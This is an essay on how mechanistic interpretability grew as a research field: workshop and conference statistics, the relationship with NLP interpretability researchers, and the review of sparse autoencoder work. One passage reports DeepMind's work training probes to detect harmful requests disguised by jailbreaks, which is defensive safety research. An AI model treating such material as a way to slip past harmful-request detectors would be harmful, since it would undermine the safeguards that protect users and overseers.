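| 800 submissions, 44% rate | 800 | about 350 | 44% | 5.7 times |
| 200 accepted, 44% rate | about 455 | 200 | 44% | 3.3 times |

The growth figures in the last column use 140 as the 2024 total. The organisers reported "140+", so the true growth is a little lower in every row. Two reported numbers support the first row, while the third would require a large error in the count of submissions. But one person's memory of an email is not obviously worse evidence than an unsourced total. An official count from the organisers would settle which row is correct.

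The conferences were growing quickly too. ICML accepted 3,260 papers in 2025. If it accepted 26.6% of the 23,918 submissions that a Heidelberg research group reports for 2026, that is about 6,360 papers, or nearly twice as many in one year. For the year before, NeurIPS is a rough guide. It accepted 4,036 papers in 2024 and, according to IntuitionLabs, 5,290 in 2025, an increase of 31%. If ICML also grew by 31% that year, its growth from 2024 to 2026 was

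1.31 × 1.95 ≈ 2.6 times.

The workshop's growth factor was about 2.2 times ICML's if it received 800 submissions (5.7 / 2.6), but only about 1.3 times if it received 455, and the looser policy on papers accepted elsewhere could account for that smaller difference. The workshop figures alone are too uncertain to show that the field outgrew ICML over these two years, but it probably did, since the number of mechanistic interpretability papers in the main tracks also rose much faster than the conferences did.

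The workshop's 25% acceptance rate isn't directly comparable to ICML's 26.6%, because the two receive different kinds of submissions. Authors can send the workshop a four-page paper, which takes much less time to write than a full conference paper. The workshop is also non-archival and allows work that is under review elsewhere. Its submissions therefore include early results and student projects as well as finished papers that ICML has already accepted.

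The acceptance rate also depends on space. A workshop has one day and a limited number of poster boards, so when submissions rise, the rate falls even if paper quality and reviewers' standards stay the same. From 2024 to 2026, the number of accepted papers apparently rose from 93 to about 200, while the acceptance rate fell from 66% to between 25% and 44%.

Workshop reviewers also differ from main-track reviewers. In August 2025, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) asked anyone who had written a mechanistic interpretability paper to help with reviewing. Such reviewers can readily spot a flawed patching experiment, but they already believe that patching experiments are worth doing. A main-track author may have to persuade a reviewer who is not yet convinced that they are.

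### What it takes to win a slot

People outside the field decide whether a conference hosts a workshop, but not which papers the workshop accepts. Neu and Paquette (2026), the two workshop chairs for ICML 2026, describe their selection process in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*. They received 247 proposals, up from about 150 the year before, and had room for 44, so 18% succeeded. Judged by acceptance rate, a crude measure, a workshop slot was harder to get than a place in the main track.

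Each proposal went first to one of the two chairs, who looked for shortcomings. A proposal could fail because its speakers had not confirmed, its schedule was not feasible, its organisers' roles were unclear, or its topic was not relevant enough to ICML. About 70 passed this check. The chairs then grouped these by topic, read them all again and debated them in video calls. They used no outside reviewers and acknowledge that some decisions were subjective and reflected their "personal taste as scientists".

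Most of the selection therefore happened in the first round, where an experienced committee had a clear advantage. The mechanistic interpretability organisers had run two successful workshops and could name speakers people wanted to hear. The 70 or so good proposals that remained had a better than even chance of acceptance. The workshop's acceptance shows that two machine learning researchers with no evident stake in the field thought it would interest the ICML audience and preferred it to at least some other well-organised topics, though they did not have to judge whether the field's results were sound.

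A popular topic could even hurt a proposal's chances. At least 60 proposals, more than a fifth of the total, had some variation on "agentic AI" in the title, and the chairs accepted only a handful of them to leave room for other subjects. When a group that had run a workshop before competed with newcomers on the same topic, the chairs sometimes chose the returning group and sometimes the newcomers.

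A workshop's past size helps its organisers get it approved again. NeurIPS requires the organisers of a returning workshop to state in their proposal how many submissions it received and how many papers it accepted. Organisers therefore benefit from attracting as many submissions as possible, which is another reason to be careful about using submission counts to measure research.

ICML (2026) also introduced a limit of eight organisers per workshop, and NeurIPS did the same this year, so the committee of twelve that ran the San Diego workshop would now be too large for either conference.

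### Meetings beyond the three conferences

Researchers have also organised meetings away from NeurIPS and ICML, and some of these are better evidence of interest from outside the founding community.

The New England Mechanistic Interpretability (NEMI) workshop is a regional meeting for universities and companies around Boston. NEMI (2025) took place at Northeastern University in August 2025, with posters on subjects from planning in language models to how image generators place objects. Alice Rigg, who had compiled the spreadsheet of ICLR submissions, presented one of the posters. Five students at Boston University organised the third meeting, NEMI (2026), with a senior committee that included Saphra, and particularly encouraged graduate students to submit. By then, doctoral students in the region could evidently work on mechanistic interpretability with colleagues nearby.

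NEMI also shows how much the term "mechanistic interpretability" has broadened. Its 2026 topics included circuits and reverse engineering, but also probes and "feature attribution methods". The last category includes saliency maps, and Olah had coined the term to distinguish his work from them.

In computer vision, where circuit analysis began, the topic had its own workshop at CVPR in 2025. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, by Rott Shaham, Gandelsman and colleagues, lists eight organisers, none of whom had organised the ICML workshop the year before. The organisers evidently looked for money outside the conference, since the workshop had a project page on Manifund, a charitable funding site. The page, *the first workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision*, described the subject as highly relevant to computer vision researchers in general.

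The Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics (IPAM) at the University of California, Los Angeles, also held a workshop, *Foundations of Interpretability*, for mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On the workshop's page, IPAM presents mechanistic interpretability as the latest stage in a history that goes back to the expert systems of the 1980s. IPAM also bluntly describes the field's past mistakes, including visually compelling explanations that were just as easy to produce from an untrained model.

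The organising committee included Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians; Been Kim; the statistician Marina Meila; and Alexander Oldenziel of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that funds AI safety research. The committee was therefore not wholly independent of the people who already wanted the field to grow, but Tao most likely joined because the questions interested him. In February 2026, EnCORE had held a three-day workshop with a similar mix of people at the University of California, San Diego. A Google DeepMind researcher spoke about a "pragmatic vision" for interpretability on the same morning as talks on statistical tests and on models built to be interpretable from the start.

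The clearest sign of outside interest is a seminar planned for 24 to 29 October 2027 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre that hosts week-long seminars in computer science. *Mechanistic Interpretation of Generative AI Models* has four organisers, James Allan, Carsten Eickhoff, Kentaro Inui and Ellie Pavlick, all of them at universities. None belonged to the committees of the ICML and NeurIPS series. The centre classifies the seminar under information retrieval, the study of search, as well as under AI and language. Academics from neighbouring subjects have adopted the topic and the name, and they are organising a meeting without the founders.

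### Should the field have its own conference?

In 2026, some people argued online that mechanistic interpretability had outgrown its workshop and should have its own conference. They cited ICLR as a precedent, since deep learning researchers had met at NeurIPS workshops before ICLR began in 2013.

There is a practical case for a dedicated conference. If the workshop really received 800 submissions, it rejected about 600 and had only one day to discuss the other 200. Workshop chairs also have to approve each new edition, and after Vienna the next meeting was more than sixteen months later. A conference could meet every year, allow longer talks and offer publications that count on a young researcher's CV.

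But ICLR is a weaker precedent than it looks. The NeurIPS workshop continued alongside it for some years. More importantly, ICLR grew large because deep learning became the standard way to do machine learning, so nearly everyone in the field had a reason to submit. Mechanistic interpretability is a way to study models that other people build, and it could grow several times larger and still be a specialty.

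BlackboxNLP, a closer comparison, covers similar research and is still a workshop. Interpretability researchers in NLP found more room for their work in ACL's own track, so they did not need to publish elsewhere.

A separate conference would also bring back a problem Distill had. If it published formal proceedings, authors would have to choose between it and NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. A student who needed a job would probably still choose the established conference, at least until hiring committees respected the new one. If it stayed non-archival, it would be a longer and more expensive workshop. Either way, most of its reviewers would come from the field, and authors who submitted there would no longer have to convince anyone outside the field.

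This year's NeurIPS workshops also weaken the argument that interpretability lacks space. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops from 454 valid proposals, to run in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta in December. Several cover related topics. Sydney will host one on interpreting the behaviour of AI agents and another on interpretable models for science, and Atlanta will host one on discovering new knowledge inside AI models. None has "mechanistic interpretability" in its title, but that need not mean that NeurIPS rejected the field. The mechanistic interpretability workshop series met at ICML in Seoul in July, and it has never met at both conferences in one year.

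The closest match at NeurIPS this year is a workshop with a broader name, *Interpretability as a Science*, in Sydney on 11 December (Sridhar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). It proposes to look for rigorous foundations for understanding language models. None of its seven organisers had served on the committees of the mechanistic interpretability series, but many researchers from that series will be there. The programme lists 49 contributions, including work by Barez, Geva, Saphra and Martin Wattenberg, who helped to organise the San Diego workshop.

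## Did the NLP interpretability community open the way?

NLP researchers helped mechanistic interpretability gain acceptance at the main machine learning conferences, but without them it would probably have been accepted about a year later at most. Most of their help came from individuals who co-wrote papers and organised workshops. The workshop and conference track that NLP researchers had set up for their own work mattered much less, because mechanistic interpretability researchers rarely used them. Who invented the field's methods is a separate question, since the people who invented them may not have helped the field publish.

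### A workshop and a track

BlackboxNLP first met in November 2018, at EMNLP. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019) reports that the workshop received 75 submissions and more than 600 people signed up. Seven years later, the mechanistic interpretability workshop in San Diego drew a similar number of people.

The programme contained a lot of linguistics. One group found that neural parsers handled unpunctuated text worse than older parsers, and others tested networks on simplified or formal languages. But many researchers looked inside the networks. Giulianelli and colleagues won the best paper award for using probes to adjust a language model's internal states. Two papers used the transformer's attention weights to recover the grammatical structure of sentences. The transformer was so new that, as Alishahi and colleagues noted, little was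 known about why it performed so well.

In 2020 ACL made interpretability a subject area of its main programme. The chairs' reason, given in ACL's *2020Q1 Reports* (2020), was that understanding the best models had become critical as researchers kept improving performance. The new track received 95 submissions and accepted 29, or 30.5%, according to ACL 2020's *General Conference Statistics* (2020). The conference as a whole accepted 22.7% of submissions, or 25.2% excluding those that authors withdrew or chairs rejected without review, which ACL did not assign to tracks. At the 25.2% rate, the interpretability track would have accepted 24 papers. A difference of five could easily be chance, so reviewers seem to have treated interpretability much like any other subject.

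The track soon became routine. NAACL, the North American conference in the same family, had one in 2021. According to the figures in NAACL's *Paper Review Process* (2021), the track accepted 28 of 110 submissions, about 25%. When Anthropic's team published its first paper on transformers that December, NLP researchers already had a workshop of their own that was three years old and a named subject area that was more than a year old.

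### What ICML's authors were reading

This success did not automatically impress machine learning researchers. In 2021 Naomi Saphra was finishing a doctorate on how language models learn. She had noticed that colleagues who studied images simply called their subject "machine learning", while she had to add "and natural language processing". For a blog post, *Against Monodomainism*, she used Google Scholar to count citations in ICML 2020 papers.

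| Search term | ICML 2020 papers |
|---|---|
| CVPR, the leading vision conference | 541 |
| ACL and its sister conferences | 169 |
| MNIST, a small set of images | 264 |
| Wikitext or PTB, two standard collections of text | 16 |

The counts are crude. A search for "ACL" can pick up irrelevant matches, in which case the real gap is larger than the counts show. Citations also do not show what a reviewer would have accepted. But a typical ICML author in 2020 was much more likely to know the vision literature than the language literature. ICML's reviewers were largely people who published there, so a strong record at BlackboxNLP would have meant little to most of them.

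Many machine learning researchers were also sceptical of interpretability for reasons that had nothing to do with NLP. Olah has recalled a senior colleague at Google Brain who dismissed the whole subject because of saliency maps. Olah wanted a new term partly so that people like this colleague would reconsider. NLP researchers could not have won these sceptics over just by succeeding at ACL, because the sceptics did not follow that conference.

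Some NLP researchers did publish at the machine learning conferences. Saphra and Wiegreffe's bibliography for *Mechanistic?* contains about ten studies of language networks' internals from ICLR and NeurIPS between 2017 and early 2022. These are the closest to later mechanistic work, with ROME added for comparison.

| Conference | Subject | Is Yonatan Belinkov a co-author? |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2017 | probes on sentence vectors | yes |
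| ICLR 2019 | important neurons in translation systems | yes |
| NeurIPS 2020 | gender bias in GPT-2 | yes |
| NeurIPS 2020 | explanations of single neurons | no |
| NeurIPS 2021 | causal abstraction | no |
| ICLR 2022 | pitfalls of analysing single neurons | yes |
| NeurIPS 2022 | editing facts in GPT (ROME) | yes |

The paper on gender bias is the conference version of the study in which Vig and colleagues overwrote neurons and attention heads. Both it and the paper on causal abstraction by Geiger and colleagues meet the narrow technical definition of "mechanistic". By that definition, mechanistic work reached the main track of NeurIPS two years before ROME, though a steady flow of such papers began only in late 2022. This is the best evidence that NLP researchers opened the way, because NeurIPS reviewers accepted their causal study of a language model's internals before anyone from the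 mechanistic interpretability community had submitted one.

It is less clear how much this helped later authors. The reviewers in 2020 may have liked a paper about gender bias without forming an opinion on interpretability. Belinkov also co-wrote five of the seven papers, so the table may reflect one productive researcher with good collaborators more than a community that had become established in machine learning.

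### The dispute of 2023

When researchers from the mechanistic interpretability community began submitting papers to conferences, NLP researchers found that many of these papers cited little work from before 2021. Several complained on social media, and Saphra and Wiegreffe collected their remarks.

Belinkov responded to a paper on reading and controlling a language model through its internal representations. He called it important work, but regretted that it ignored "a large body of work" from the previous five years or so, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas wrote dryly that he was excited it was again the time of year "when we reinvent probing". Shauli Ravfogel complained that many of the claims in a post that used an autoencoder had been published before, and he strongly suspected that many of the findings did not need the autoencoder. Yoav Artzi traced a supposedly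 new ability of language models to an example from a 2014 paper, though he conceded that current models were probably much better at it.

Some of these complaints are about credit, and others are about whether the results were good. If a paper leaves out the best existing baseline, as Belinkov alleged, readers cannot tell whether the new method is an improvement. An experimenter could test Ravfogel's suspicion by repeating the analysis without the autoencoder. Andreas's joke is mostly about credit. None of the remarks concerns circuits of interacting attention heads, where the newcomers had the strongest claim to originality.

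The evidence for the dispute is also rather one-sided, since two NLP researchers selected the posts. One post suggests that the newcomers had neglected at least one other field besides NLP. Its anonymous author thought Anthropic should have built on compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, and on the work of academics who had spent years on it.

Belinkov, who helped to organise BlackboxNLP, also asked mechanistic interpretability researchers to submit their work to the workshop and the main NLP conferences, even if they disagreed with other approaches. He pointed out that BlackboxNLP had been the largest workshop in NLP for several years and that all the main conferences had an interpretability track. He said that meeting at the same conferences would help the community to grow.

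The two sides met at BlackboxNLP in Singapore on 7 December 2023. The organisers had invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to join an hour-long panel on the subject at the end of the day. On the panel, Neel Nanda conceded that his community was newly trying to publish in peer-reviewed venues, but not in the specialised NLP ones.

He was something of an exception himself, since BlackboxNLP's *Proceedings of the Sixth Workshop* (2023) list him as first author of one of only eight papers that the organisers chose for talks. The talk was scheduled for that same morning. The workshop was also more welcoming than the posts suggested. Its topics included "mechanistic interpretability and reverse engineering of neural computations", and one of its two invited speakers, Antoine Bosselut, called his talk *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Reasoning*.

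### Why the newcomers stayed away

One obstacle was that ACL's guidelines barred authors from posting a non-anonymous version of a paper online from one month before the submission deadline until they received a decision or withdrew the paper. For example, if the deadline was 15 June, a team that finished its experiments on 1 June could post the results on a forum that day or submit them to ACL, but not both. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR had no such rule. ACL's rule made it unattractive to researchers who were used to publishing as soon as they had something to show.

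Some NLP researchers disliked the rule too. Michael Saxon thought it put young NLP researchers at a disadvantage to those who published at ICLR, CVPR or NeurIPS and could publicise their work at once. He blamed policies like this one for driving people away, but he also blamed the newcomers for not reading the literature.

ACL dropped the rule for papers submitted to its 15 February 2024 deadline. If the rule had been the main obstacle, mechanistic interpretability researchers should have started to attend. Nine months later, Saphra and Wiegreffe presented *Mechanistic?* at BlackboxNLP and wrote on one slide that members of the community "rarely attend" ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, "despite outreach". The rule was probably not the main reason they stayed away, although nine months covers only a few submission deadlines and habits change slowly.

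A simpler explanation is that they preferred machine learning conferences, where they could reach the people who build the models. Many also had no ties to NLP. MATS, the AI safety fellowship, had become an important way for people from outside machine learning to enter the field, and popular guides often covered the literature only from 2021 or 2022 onward. A newcomer who learned the subject this way might not have heard of BlackboxNLP.

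Subject matter was a weaker reason. A paper about a network that adds numbers would look out of place at a conference on language, and Nanda sent his work on grokking to ICLR. But in 2023 the BlackboxNLP workshop accepted one paper on how transformers learn to add and another on circuits in transformers that search trees. Work like this might have been harder to get into ACL's main track, though researchers could at least have presented it at the workshop.

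### Shared papers and shared stages

Co-authorship is the easiest form of help to document. Of the five early main-track papers, from ROME to sparse autoencoders, only ROME had an author from NLP interpretability. Over the next two years, such authors became much more common. The table below lists eleven papers on network internals from Saphra and Wiegreffe's bibliography, plus the paper on automated circuit discovery.

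| Main-track paper | Conference | Author from NLP interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Grokking on modular addition | ICLR 2023 | none |
| Indirect-object circuit | ICLR 2023 | none |
| Grokking outside algorithmic tasks | ICLR 2023 | none |
| Automated circuit discovery | NeurIPS 2023 | none |
| Steering a model towards truthful answers | NeurIPS 2023 | none |
| Greater-than circuit in GPT-2 | NeurIPS 2023 | Michael Hanna |
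| Two ways for a network to explain addition | NeurIPS 2023 | Jacob Andreas |
| Sparse autoencoders | ICLR 2024 | none |
| An illusion in activation patching | ICLR 2024 | Atticus Geiger |
| Circuit components that several tasks share | ICLR 2024 | Ellie Pavlick |
| How models suddenly acquire syntax | ICLR 2024 | Naomi Saphra |
| Concepts as directions | ICML 2024 | none |

Five of the twelve papers had at least one author from NLP interpretability. The true share may well be lower, because a bibliography about the relationship between the two communities probably contains more joint work than a random selection would. The sample is also small, and a few classifications are debatable.

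Three of these five papers were collaborations between the two communities. Hanna wrote his with Alexandre Variengien, one of the researchers behind the indirect-object circuit, and Andreas joined Max Tegmark on a paper published the same year as his joke about probing. Geiger worked with Nanda on a danger in activation patching. When a researcher overwrites an activation along a single direction, the output may change even if the model does not normally use that direction. Geiger, Nanda and their co-authors called this an illusion. Geiger then co-wrote a reply arguing that such effects follow naturally from the geometry of the model's representations and can reveal its true structure. By then, people from the two communities could disagree in detail about a technical point, whereas earlier complaints had been about missing citations.

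The two groups also took part in the same events. Geva and Geiger helped organise the first mechanistic interpretability workshop in 2024, and established NLP researchers often spoke at the mechanistic interpretability community's meetings. Nanda and Geiger were both on a panel at a NeurIPS workshop on intervening in AI models (*Panel Discussion*, 2024).

Supervision is harder to trace, because author lists do not show who supervised whom. Jacob Steinhardt, the academic on both the grokking paper and the indirect-object paper, did not come from NLP interpretability. NLP researchers with university posts were probably more important later. Many students wanted to work on mechanistic interpretability, few of its founders were professors, and people such as Pavlick and Belinkov already ran research groups on closely related subjects. Two of the four organisers of the Dagstuhl seminar planned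 for 2027, Pavlick and Kentaro Inui, had co-written papers in the 2023 BlackboxNLP programme.

### Reviewers and subject areas

NLP researchers may also have helped as reviewers. BlackboxNLP's 2023 programme committee had 72 members, including Hewitt, Ravfogel, Saphra and Wiegreffe. They would have known how to judge a probe or a patching experiment, and any who also reviewed for ICLR or NeurIPS could have bid to review mechanistic papers. But those conferences do not reveal who reviewed which paper, so outsiders cannot check how often this happened.

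It is also unclear whether reviewers from NLP interpretability would have been lenient. Someone who had just complained online about reinvented methods might have been the harshest reviewer a mechanistic paper could get. ICLR also may not have assigned these papers to NLP reviewers. The grokking paper, for example, was listed under "Social Aspects of Machine Learning".

That choice of heading is also evidence that ACL's track did not serve as a model. The machine learning conferences had no equivalent of "Interpretability and Analysis" when mechanistic papers began to arrive, and ICML still lists interpretability under trustworthy machine learning six years after ACL created its track. ACL's track gave NLP researchers a regular place to publish and probably helped some of them build careers. Mechanistic interpretability researchers could have submitted to it too, but Nanda's concession in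 Singapore suggests that very few did.

### NLP researchers adopt the name

In return, the newcomers brought new enthusiasm for interpretability. BlackboxNLP received 75 submissions in 2018 and 66 in 2023, while the first mechanistic interpretability workshop received more than 140 in 2024. NLP researchers could also submit to the main conferences, but that explains only part of the difference. In 2023, for example, BlackboxNLP gave space to 19 interpretability papers that EMNLP had already accepted for its *Findings* volume.

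Many NLP researchers responded by calling their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe give practical reasons: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." They also mention the free pizza at student societies at elite universities, which discuss AI risk and mechanistic interpretability over meals. When Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, asked researchers who had not yet started a doctorate which area excited them most, they "overwhelmingly" chose mechanistic interpretability. He did not know how that had happened. Using the term also let NLP researchers signal that they were taking part in the conversation.

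Hinrich Schütze's work illustrates the change. At the first BlackboxNLP in 2018, he co-wrote a paper that used a form of saliency analysis to find the most influential words and phrases in a sentence. In 2026 he and 27 co-authors published *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues), a survey of "actionable mechanistic interpretability", in the *Findings* volume of ACL. It covers methods for finding and changing the parts of a model that matter, to make models safer, more capable and more efficient.

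Kowalska and Kwaśnicka disagree, and write that academics have not broadly adopted the term "mechanistic". But they are describing all of explainable AI, where many people work on medical or tabular data and have no reason to use the word. Both accounts can be right if the term has spread mainly among people who study language models.

NLP researchers with tenure and their own workshop adopted the term "mechanistic interpretability" from a group that had published mainly on blogs. This counts against the idea that NLP researchers were gatekeepers. If the newcomers had needed their approval to get into the conferences, the newcomers would probably have adopted the established vocabulary.

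### Have the communities merged?

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka write that the dispute eventually led to a "productive dialogue" in which both communities re-examined and combined their methods. They give no examples, but BlackboxNLP's 2025 programme contains several. At least six of the 28 full papers listed in its *Accepted Papers* deal with sparse autoencoders, circuits or individual attention heads.

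In one of them, researchers took up a traditional linguistic question, whether a phrase beginning with "with" describes the action or the object. In "she ate the pizza with a fork" it describes the eating, and in "she ate the pizza with olives" it describes the pizza. Google's Gemma 2 model was more likely to produce the first kind of phrase when either would fit. The researchers searched for attention heads that promoted it, and by scaling the output of a single head they reduced the first kind to 33% of the model's continuations and raised the second to 36%. The experiment applied a method few linguists would have used in 2018 to a question few people from the AI safety community would have thought of.

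Another team used a sparse autoencoder to find features that carried private information, then suppressed them. The share of email addresses that the model leaked fell from 5.15% to zero, and the model kept more than 99.4% of its usefulness on other tasks. A third paper introduced circuit-tracer, a free software library for finding circuits of features. The programme also included studies of Chinese classifiers (words placed between a number and a noun) and of how language models interpret plural pronouns, so BlackboxNLP still covers more than mechanistic interpretability.

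The two communities now largely share their methods, but their researchers have only partly merged. In November 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe could still ask a BlackboxNLP audience for a show of hands from those who identified with each community. Most of the movement since then has been from NLP towards mechanistic interpretability. Wiegreffe helped organise the San Diego workshop, following Geva and Geiger, and Saphra joined the senior committee of the regional workshop in Boston. There is much less sign of mechanistic interpretability researchers taking on such work for ACL.

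### Without the NLP community

If nobody in NLP had studied the insides of language models, but the newcomers had somehow obtained the same methods, the first main-track papers would have come only a little later. There would have been no ROME, but the grokking and indirect-object papers appeared at ICLR a few months after it, and neither had an author from NLP interpretability. Both had an academic collaborator, Steinhardt, and their subject, language models, was rapidly becoming the centre of machine learning. The first workshop would probably have taken place too, since five of its seven organisers came from outside that field.

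The growth that followed depended more on NLP researchers. If all five of their papers in the table of twelve had never existed, seven would remain. In a field whose output grows by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to make up such a loss is

delay = ln(12/7) / ln g.

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* reports 3.7-fold growth in 2025, which gives a delay of about five months. Publications in the Scopus database grew more slowly, from 9 in 2023 to 23 in 2024, which gives a delay of about seven months.

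This could be an overestimate, because Tegmark, Nanda or Variengien might have written similar papers with other people. It could also be an underestimate, because professors train students who go on to write papers, so without NLP supervisors the field would have grown more slowly every year and the delay would have lengthened. A total delay of six months to a year seems most likely, though the effect of having fewer trained students is hard to measure and could make it longer.

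The absence of an NLP interpretability community would have affected NLP conferences more than mainstream machine learning conferences. The share of interpretability papers at ACL in 2025 was about twice that at CVPR, and the mechanistic interpretability community, which rarely submitted to ACL, would not have written many of them.

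## Has conference review changed the research?

Conference review has somewhat changed how researchers test and present their methods, but in the clearest test case, sparse autoencoders, it did not uncover the main problems. Researchers found those problems without reviewers' help and published them on websites, forums and preprint servers before the findings appeared in conference proceedings.

### A claim on Anthropic's website

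Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on the company's website in October 2023. They claimed that a sparse autoencoder can divide a model's activations into features that are much easier to interpret than neurons. Cunningham and colleagues had reported a similar result shortly before, in a preprint that ICLR later accepted.

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion examples of its activations and focused on one with 4,096 features. One of these features responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The neuron that behaved most like this feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

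When Bricken and colleagues removed the feature, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. They also trained a second transformer from a different random starting point and found a feature there whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with the first feature's. The paper discusses compressed sensing, which an anonymous critic had complained Anthropic should have built on. The team had tried several classic methods before choosing a simpler one that could handle more data.

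Bricken and colleagues acknowledged in the paper that their detailed examples were "cherry-picked", since they had chosen features that were easy to analyse. They had also spent a long time looking for a metric for judging whether an autoencoder was working, but found nothing satisfactory. They relied instead on several rough guides, including whether the features seemed interpretable when they looked at them.

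### Comparisons with simpler methods

*Towards Monosemanticity* mainly compared sparse autoencoders with neurons. A sparse autoencoder can easily beat neurons and still be worse than a method that takes a few minutes to set up. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this possibility on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Most of the team worked at Stanford, and two members, Atticus Geiger and Christopher Potts, had carried out the 2020 study of how BERT handles negation.

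They took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from a public list of autoencoder features. In the detection test, a method had to tell passages that expressed the concept from passages that did not. In the steering test, it had to make the model bring the concept into its answer to an unrelated request. One of the simplest methods is the difference in means,

w = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it).

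To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of w to its activations. With a sparse autoencoder, the researcher adds the direction of a feature instead. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), following the request (r) and fluency (f), and the overall score was

3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f),

or zero if any of the three was zero. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points therefore scores 1.5, but an answer that talks only about the bridge and ignores the request scores nothing.

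| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method by Wu and colleagues | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not tested |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

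Prompting steered the model far better than adding any autoencoder feature. Judging by the last two rows, the autoencoder's poor detection score seems largely due to its labels, which a language model had written. When Wu and colleagues instead picked the feature that best separated a set of labelled examples, detection improved to 0.917. Steering did not improve, so bad labels cannot fully explain the autoencoder's poor results. Counting words did about as well at detection, which suggests that the vocabulary of the artificial test passages often revealed the concept.

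The result is also still disputed. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) claims in its full title that sparse autoencoders can "outperform simple baselines" after all, and uses AxBench's own ratings in its experiments. Another preprint from the same month, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), questions the tests themselves.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, mostly compared sparse autoencoders with each other. Researchers had usually judged a new design by how well it reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. One measure of this is

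loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀),

where H is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activations, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace them. If these are 2, 2.4 and 10, the autoencoder has recovered 95% of the loss.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together, reconstructed its input slightly less accurately than the best of the other designs but scored highest on five of the eight measures. Reconstruction accuracy was therefore a poor guide to how useful an autoencoder would be.

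One reason is a fault called feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so a "mammal" feature and a "pig" feature would both be active on the word "pig". Training rewards the autoencoder for using fewer active features, so it can instead learn "pig" and "mammal except pig", and only one of these is active on "pig". In the same way, a feature for words that start with S may be active on 95% of them and miss the rest for no apparent reason. In most designs, absorption was worse in larger autoencoders.

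*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which ICML lists for 2026, tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them explained about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7–9% of the features. This shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct data well without finding the right features, though it does not show how many features autoencoders miss in a real language model.

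### Negative results on a forum

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results on the AI safety forums. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described the post as a collection of snippets they had not considered "a good fit for turning into a paper".

They wanted to detect users' harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others, some of which used unfamiliar jailbreaks. Some harmless examples looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question.

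Smith and colleagues found that an ordinary linear probe, which can use everything in the activations, was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar examples. A probe using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data, and one using about 20 features fitted it but did noticeably worse on the new jailbreaks. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The researchers had expected the linear probe to do better on familiar examples, but thought a probe restricted to a few features might do better on unfamiliar ones because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

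The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket. The team corrected this before the comparison. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may have helped the linear probes, which could otherwise have learned to detect brackets.

The team decided to give less priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders, based on several results, including those of Wu and colleagues. It thought the field had probably invested too much in the method.

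The comments under the post amounted to an informal review. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked on SAEBench, argued that the experiment tested the wrong claim. He wrote that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce a better probe, because a classifier that uses only a few sensible concepts does not necessarily generalise better than one that uses everything. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that the experiment was only one of his reasons for changing his mind, and that it should not be this hard to find a use for autoencoders if they were really so good.

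A conference reviewer could have raised Marks's objection, but the public might not have seen it, and Marks knew the subject unusually well. Other comments were less useful. One reader corrected a figure caption, another criticised the post for omitting something covered in its conclusions, and a third advertised his own unrelated project. Nobody was responsible for making sure that important objections came up or that the authors answered them.

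### Which channel found the problems first?

Most of the important criticisms were public before ICML met in July 2025.

| Date | Problem | First public version |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | no satisfactory measure of success | Anthropic's website |
| 2024 | steering with features can damage a model's other abilities | Anthropic's website, among others |
| September 2024 | feature absorption | preprint |
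| January 2025 | simpler methods are better at steering | preprint |
| February 2025 | simpler probes are as good in difficult conditions | preprint |
| March 2025 | linear probes are better at detecting harmful requests | forum post |

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported the February result and appeared in ICML's proceedings, as did SAEBench. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan helped write both this paper and the DeepMind post, so the two channels often had the same writers.

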